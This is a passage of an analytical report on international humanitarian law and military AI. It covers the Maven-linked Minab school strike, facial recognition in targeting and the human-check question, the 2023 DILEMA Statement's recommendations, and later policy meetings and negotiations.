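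Maven's part in this strike is disputed. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Overreliance on Palantir AI System Contributed to US Strike* (2026) reports that officials involved in the Pentagon investigation blamed excessive reliance on Maven, along with old intelligence and rushed targeting. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Former officials told O'Connor that AI systems in the war had largely worked as programmed and that the people using them may be unable to keep up. Retired general David Petraeus believes a human made the final decision. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November 2026.

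The reported warnings matter most for the legal question. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials repeatedly ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Ignoring such alerts is a different failure from trusting the software too much, although hurried staff could easily do both, accepting the recommended target and dismissing the alert attached to it.

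On any of these accounts, this was a mistake of fact, not a technical error. Nothing in the reporting suggests that equipment malfunctioned. The information was wrong because nobody had updated it, much like the map behind the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Whether the law excuses the mistake depends on what checks were feasible. A school is a fixed site, and the United States and Israel chose the day the war began, so planners should have had time to check the school again. If they also ignored warnings, the mistake was plainly unreasonable.

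Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concludes that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions, and Amnesty International largely agrees. The United States has never ratified Additional Protocol I, but most lawyers regard the duty to verify targets as customary law, which binds the United States anyway. A UN mission went further and saw grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

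Pacholska's approach therefore gives a fairly clear answer on state responsibility without settling what Maven did. This is a strength, given how long governments can keep such facts secret. Maven's role matters more for preventing a similar strike. If staff ignored warnings, the military could block any target with old intelligence until someone re-verifies it. If Maven presented old information as current, Maven itself needs to change. An official quoted by KEYT traced the failures back years and through several layers, which fits Hathaway and Khan's argument about faulty systems.

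### Recognising a face

In a 2025 article, Pacholska and Ido Rosenzweig argue that IHL is neutral between technologies, so whether an attacker may lawfully use facial recognition to identify people depends on how it is used. In a conventional war between states, it is of little use because a soldier in uniform is a lawful target whoever he is. It is useful when an army is looking for a particular person, or for members of an armed group who dress like everyone else. It doesn't help with a farmer who takes up a rifle for one afternoon, since he is a target because of what he is doing. They also warn that a list of known faces may lead an army to punish people who have stopped fighting by attacking them, which the law does not allow.

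Facial recognition software converts a face into a set of measurements and compares them with stored ones. Rosenzweig and Pacholska distinguish authentication, which confirms that a person is who the user thinks, as when a phone unlocks for its owner, from identification, which picks out a person among others. Zwanenburg (2026), in *Legal Issues Arising from the Military Use of AI-Supported Biometrics*, makes the same distinction, between one-to-one and one-to-many comparison. He finds that adding AI to biometrics mostly amplifies existing legal issues, which fits Pacholska's general view that AI rarely requires separate law.

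Rosenzweig and Pacholska report that facial recognition has success rates of over 99% in ideal conditions, with photographs taken for the purpose, but error rates of 20% and above when the subject is moving or the background is unclear. Users can require a higher confidence score before the software reports a match, but then it misses more of the people they are looking for. An Amazon system wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with police photographs when the American Civil Liberties Union tested it at an 80% confidence threshold. Amazon replied that it recommended 95% for law enforcement. Rosenzweig and Pacholska know of no public information on the thresholds that armies use.

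Even a very accurate system can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose a drone scans 10,000 people leaving a city, ten of whom are wanted commanders. The software recognises 99% of the commanders and wrongly matches 1% of everyone else. It will flag about ten commanders and about 100 other people, so a flagged person has roughly a one in eleven chance of being a commander. A stricter threshold might cut the false matches to 0.1%, or about ten people, but if the software then found only seven of the commanders, most of those flagged would still be the wrong people.

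Rosenzweig and Pacholska use two scenarios to test the role of the human. In scenario A, an elite unit is sent to kill person X. A drone scans the area and recognises X, and the unit's commander orders the attack. In scenario B, an armed drone searches for person Y, who is expected to be alone in a secluded place, recognises her and kills her without human approval. Rosenzweig and Pacholska see no legal difference between the two scenarios if the unit in scenario A attacks at once without checking the match. DILEMA started from a similar worry about the human role.

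The article classes both scenarios as authentication, but a drone that scans an area compares every face it detects with the target's. Each additional face is another chance of a false match, just as in the crowd. Scenario B largely avoids this because Y is alone, but the same system would be far more dangerous over a market. The article suggests that using unreliable recognition software could breach a duty of care and make a mistaken attack indiscriminate. On that view, choosing a tool unsuited to the place is itself the breach, even if everyone later acts on its output in good faith.

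For now, they regard human confirmation as the main safeguard, and probably the only one. But if software becomes better than people even in poor field conditions, they see "no logical reason" to prefer human confirmation, and a drone could then kill an identified target by itself if this would not cause excessive civilian harm. This position differs greatly from DILEMA's aim that military AI should never replace soldiers' critical judgement.

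They put human performance at 97.53%, which is also the standard human score on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a test built from news photographs of well-known people. Participants judged whether two tightly cropped faces belonged to the same person. When they saw the whole photograph, they scored 99.2%. Nobody was tired or under fire, and each judgement involved only two pictures. The 97.53% score is therefore weak evidence of how well a soldier could recognise a stranger through a drone's camera, and a poor benchmark for deciding when the soldier is no longer needed.

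Even a better benchmark would not support their conclusion that the human is redundant, because a less accurate checker can still catch a more accurate one's errors. Suppose the software wrongly matches one stranger in 100, and a human checker wrongly accepts one in 40. If their errors are independent, requiring both to agree leaves one wrong match in 4,000. The second check takes time and will reject some real targets, which may matter if the threat is urgent, so these drawbacks should be weighed in each case.

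A face match also doesn't establish that the person is a lawful target or that nothing short of killing would remove the threat. Rosenzweig and Pacholska assume both in their scenarios, but in the field somebody has to establish them. As Andersin points out, recognition software cannot tell whether a person is *hors de combat*, meaning out of the fight through surrender, wounds or capture. A drone could correctly identify Y's face without detecting that she has her hands up in surrender.

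The benefit of a second check depends on its independence, which automation bias threatens. A checker who first sees "match, 99%" will tend to see a resemblance. An army could reduce the problem by showing the checker the two pictures before the software's answer, and by mixing in known false matches to test whether the checker rejects them.

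## The 2023 DILEMA Statement and the project's policy work

In January 2023 six members of the project turned their research into ten recommendations for policymakers, the Asser Institute's *DILEMA Statement on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military*. Berenice Boutin, Klaudia Klonowska, Magdalena Pacholska, Sadjad Soltanzadeh, Taylor Woodcock and Tomasz Żurek wrote it together. The group of four lawyers, a philosopher and a computer scientist had to agree on every line, so no single recommendation shows Pacholska's individual view. None of the ten calls for a new treaty or a ban.

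### The ten recommendations

The team first asks governments to widen international talks beyond autonomous weapons to include decision-support software for intelligence, surveillance and finding targets, such as the Gospel. It also asks them to deal with the legal and ethical problems before their forces adopt this software, and to examine how several systems work in combination. For example, one program might pick out a house from phone records, a second might estimate how many people are inside, and a third might match the house to a bomb. If each is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only about 86% of the time, which reviewing each program separately would miss.

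The second recommendation concerns vocabulary. Diplomats discussing autonomous weapons had relied on "meaningful human control", the idea that people must keep real control over the use of force. The team thought this too crude for software that influences what a person sees and thinks. They preferred "human agency", which they tied to how people reason, perceive, set goals and decide. Klonowska explained the objection a month later at REAIM, an intergovernmental summit on responsible military AI, as Woodcock (2023) reports in *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction*. The term "control" implies that the human judges the machine from outside, when in practice nobody can separate the human's influence on a decision from the machine's. It also invites a yes-or-no answer, but an officer using the same software may influence the outcome much more with five hours to examine a recommendation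 than with one.

The criticism is fair, but agency is harder to write into a rule. A treaty can require that an operator be able to cancel an attack, and an inspector can check whether the cancel button works. The team offers no comparable test of whether an officer has exercised agency. Neil Davison of the International Committee of the Red Cross, who spoke on the same panel, treated control and agency as serving the same purpose, keeping people tied to their legal and ethical duties. He also named practical conditions, such as time to deliberate and other information to check the output against. Governments could regulate those conditions under either term.

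Two recommendations deal with design. Developers should build systems that promote agency, stay within moral limits and comply with international law, and choose goals, parameters and training data by legal and moral standards. Companies should involve the people who will use the system, along with legal advisers and ethicists. The team reasons that people also exercise agency when they design a system, because their choices affect what it later does in the field. As an example of how design can go wrong, Davison noted that some forces target men of a certain age who carry weapons in a certain area, which is not a lawful basis for an attack. Software that learns from those attacks will repeat the unlawful practice.

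On responsibility, the joint position is closer to Boutin's than to the one in Pacholska's 2022 article. The position is that the rules on state and individual responsibility are useful before anyone is hurt, because they deter harmful conduct and promote compliance. States must therefore ensure that they, and private companies under their jurisdiction, develop AI in line with IHL and human rights law.

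The sixth and seventh recommendations are the hardest to reconcile with her later work. The team accepted that people have limits and that AI can help them make better and more lawful decisions. But it said governments should not delegate to machines any decision that, for legal or moral reasons, necessarily requires human judgement. It did not list those decisions, which leaves the most contested question open. The team also asked governments to assess what humans and machines do together instead of comparing their performance. Klonowska and Woodcock later developed this point in a book chapter. According to the Asser Institute's *Rhetoric and regulation* (2025), they argue that the usual measures of speed and accuracy can create misleading expectations, given the realities of war. They also argue that comparing humans with AI overlooks how the two interact and how this changes the way armies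 choose targets.

Pacholska and Rosenzweig made this kind of comparison in their article on facial recognition, arguing that human confirmation could become unnecessary once software outperforms people in the field. Pacholska may have changed her mind in the two years between the texts, or she may have accepted the 2023 wording as a compromise.

The article fits better with the eighth recommendation. The team warned that using data-driven algorithms to identify human targets carries serious risks of breaking the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions, and asked that humans define precise criteria for such targets. An army has a precise criterion when it searches for one named commander by face, but not when it lets software work out from old data what a fighter looks like.

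The team recommended testing AI before deployment through experiments, simulations and exercises with soldiers, both to catch malfunctions and to see how people use the software. It also recommended that AI used in targeting go through legal review and certification under Article 36, and that armies keep monitoring it once it is in use. At the REAIM panel, Gregor Pavlin of the defence company Thales explained that testing is difficult because an army would have to test a system in almost every possible situation to establish that it is right in 99.9% of cases. Even in one unchanging setting, it would take about 3,000 tests without an error to be 95% confident of that figure. If the enemy then repaints its vehicles, the results may no longer hold. *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (2026), a chapter in the project's later book, discusses the same uncertainty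 in both autonomous weapons and decision support.

The last recommendation is to train soldiers, policymakers and developers in the law, automation bias and the limits of AI. None of the ten points deals with the pace of decisions, which became the central problem in the reports about Lavender a year later. Davison did raise it at the panel, asking whether IHL "sets a speed limit", since the law requires human judgement and judgement takes time.

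### Meetings in The Hague and Seoul

The REAIM panel took place in The Hague on 15 February 2023 as one of 35 breakout sessions at a summit with over 2,000 participants. Boutin moderated, and the fourth speaker was Jurriaan van Diggelen of the Dutch research organisation TNO. Woodcock does not record Pacholska as taking part.

Van Diggelen said that software may calculate the danger to troops or the chance that a mission succeeds, but a person must decide how to trade one off against the other. This distinction bears on the project's own attempt to model proportionality. The panellists disagreed about new law. Pavlin feared that regulations would leave loopholes and block development, and preferred a standard way of analysing each application, as in aviation. Davison repeated the Red Cross position that autonomous weapons need new international rules, but left open whether decision-support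 systems do too.

The Asser Institute's *DILEMA 2023 Conference* (2023) lists Pacholska as one of nine organisers of the project's conference in The Hague on 12 and 13 October 2023, and as chair of a panel on how military AI affects conflict. On her panel, Henning Lahmann was scheduled to speak on algorithmic warfare and the right to self-determination, Michael Wildenauer on allies with different ethical outlooks, and Tal Mimran on the Israeli military's use of AI. Four months later, Mimran and Pacholska co-wrote the post about the Gospel with others.

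Another contributor, Elisabeth Hoffberger-Pippan, applied Article 36 to large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. One of her examples is Hermes, an experimental model that students at a US Marine Corps school used in a planning exercise. She thinks such models are most likely decision-support systems, which the duty of review arguably covers. A model that recommends targets raises different legal questions from one that plays no part in targeting.

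The day before the conference, the project held a closed expert meeting on the principle of distinction. The Asser Institute's *Expert Meeting on Distinction and Discrimination under IHL* (2023) describes the planned subject as AI that uses sensors to find targets, and how the ban on attacking civilians relates to the ban on indiscriminate attacks. An attack is indiscriminate if, for example, the attacker uses a weapon that cannot be directed at a specific military objective. This is relevant to the honest mistakes in Pacholska's 2022 article because the commander's defence looks weaker if the system could never reliably tell villagers from fighters. The announcement doesn't list participants or mention any role for Pacholska.

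The project had been interested in honest mistakes before she arrived. The Asser Institute's *Past Events* includes a conference called "Honest Errors?", held in June 2021, three months before her fellowship began. Its subject was combat decisions since the Hostage case, in which General Rendulic and others were tried at Nuremberg.

For the second REAIM summit, in Seoul on 9 September 2024, the project organised a session on explainability. The Asser Institute's *Unpacking explainability in military artificial intelligence* (2024) defines this generally as the ability to describe a system's internal workings in a way that people understand. The planned questions were whether law, ethics or military practice requires explainability, and how to make explanations usable under operational conditions. Van Diggelen had said at the first summit that officers may follow software blindly if they cannot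 tell how it reached its answer, but may have no time to read a long explanation. Marta Bo moderated the session, and the Asser Institute's *Breakout Session at REAIM 2024* (2024) lists Woodcock, Zena Assaad, Tom Hong and Nathan Wood as speakers. Pacholska, whose fellowship had ended nine days earlier, was not among them.

### The Opinio Juris symposium

In April 2024 Pacholska and the legal scholar Lena Trabucco edited a week of posts about military AI on Opinio Juris, an international law blog. The notes for the *OpinioJuris Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict* episode of the podcast Law and the Future of War connect the project with meaningful human control, a term that Trabucco and Pacholska (2024) don't use in their introduction to *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*. They start from "responsible AI", a phrase then common in military policy, and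 argue that its practical meaning remains elusive. Because public debate was polarised and researchers in different fields rarely read each other's work, they wanted to bring together lawyers, engineers, soldiers and policy experts before the Seoul summit.

Several of the eleven posts still concern human control. Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general, proposed five levels of risk, which would let an army require closer supervision of software that recommends targets than of software that orders spare parts. Lauren Sanders explained Australia's "system of controls". Bo and Jessica Dorsey warned about the speed of unregulated decision support, and Georgia Hinds examined the legal issues in designing and using decision support. Ingvild Bode and Anna Nadibaidze argued that working with machines may fundamentally change the quality of human agency, which is very close to DILEMA's founding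 concern.

The editors, by contrast, count themselves among the scholars who regard "the risk of unintended engagements" as the central issue in responsible AI. Pacholska's villagers are victims of an unintended engagement, because the commander meant to shoot fighters. An approach that starts from such mistakes will sometimes object to different things than one that starts from agency. For example, if an officer approves fifty recommendations without reading them and all fifty are lawful targets, nobody has been attacked by mistake, but the officer has exercised hardly any agency.

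Trabucco and Pacholska also group the post on agency with those about concerns that military AI "might arguably raise", and say the closing post, by Gary Corn, deals with accountability problems that military AI "purportedly raises". The two adverbs are only slight evidence of Pacholska's own view, since they appear in an introduction to other people's work, but they match her published position that existing law already covers most of the accountability problem.

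### The 2026 book

*Legal, Ethical, and Technical Dilemmas in Military Artificial Intelligence*, an open-access book from the project edited by Boutin, Woodcock and Soltanzadeh (2026), came out in April 2026. Its thirteen chapters cover concepts, law, ethics, engineering and governance. Six have nearly the same titles as papers at the 2023 conference, including Hoffberger-Pippan's on language models and one on the psychological effects on soldiers of handing life-or-death decisions to machines. The book also covers cyber operations and technologically enhanced soldiers, so it is as broad as the statement's first recommendation. It goes further than the statement in calling for clearly stated limits on the use of AI.

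Pacholska is not one of the editors. The bookseller Wildy's contents list gives chapter titles without authors, so it doesn't show whether she wrote one. The title closest to her work is "Between Negligence and Malfunction", on responsibility for AI failures. Her 2022 article makes a similar distinction between mistakes and technical errors, but other members of the project also worked on responsibility and could have written the chapter.

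### Policy since the statement

Governments have since widened their discussions much as the team recommended, though there is no evidence that the statement caused this. The Dutch foreign ministry launched a global commission on military AI (GC REAIM) at the 2023 summit. The commission's guidance report, *Responsible by Design* (2025), covers the risks, opportunities and governance of AI across the military domain, the scope the team had asked for. The report's title also shares the statement's emphasis on design, though "by design" is a common phrase in technology policy.

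Some of the same people took part in both efforts. HCSS, the Hague research centre that serves as the commission's secretariat, lists Assaad as one of its experts and Jimena Viveros, who wrote for the Opinio Juris symposium, as a commissioner. This overlap does not show that one group persuaded the other. Commission members also took part in the third REAIM summit, which HCSS's *GC REAIM Regional Meeting Seoul, South Korea* places in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026.

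In June 2026, states held exchanges on military AI at the UN in Geneva, for which Human Rights Watch prepared its briefing on protecting civilians. The practical point of the team's first recommendation was that a forum on military AI in general can discuss decision support without first arguing over whether a program counts as a weapon.

Negotiations limited to autonomous weapons have gone further. In 2023 the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty on particular kinds of weapons, told an expert group to work out the elements of a possible agreement, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. In November 2026 governments in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules. The United States and Russia have resisted binding rules.

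Much will depend on how the drafters define an autonomous weapon. If a weapon stops being autonomous as soon as a person approves each target, an army could escape the rules by adding an officer who presses a button every 20 seconds. The drafters could prevent this by specifying how much time and information that officer must have.
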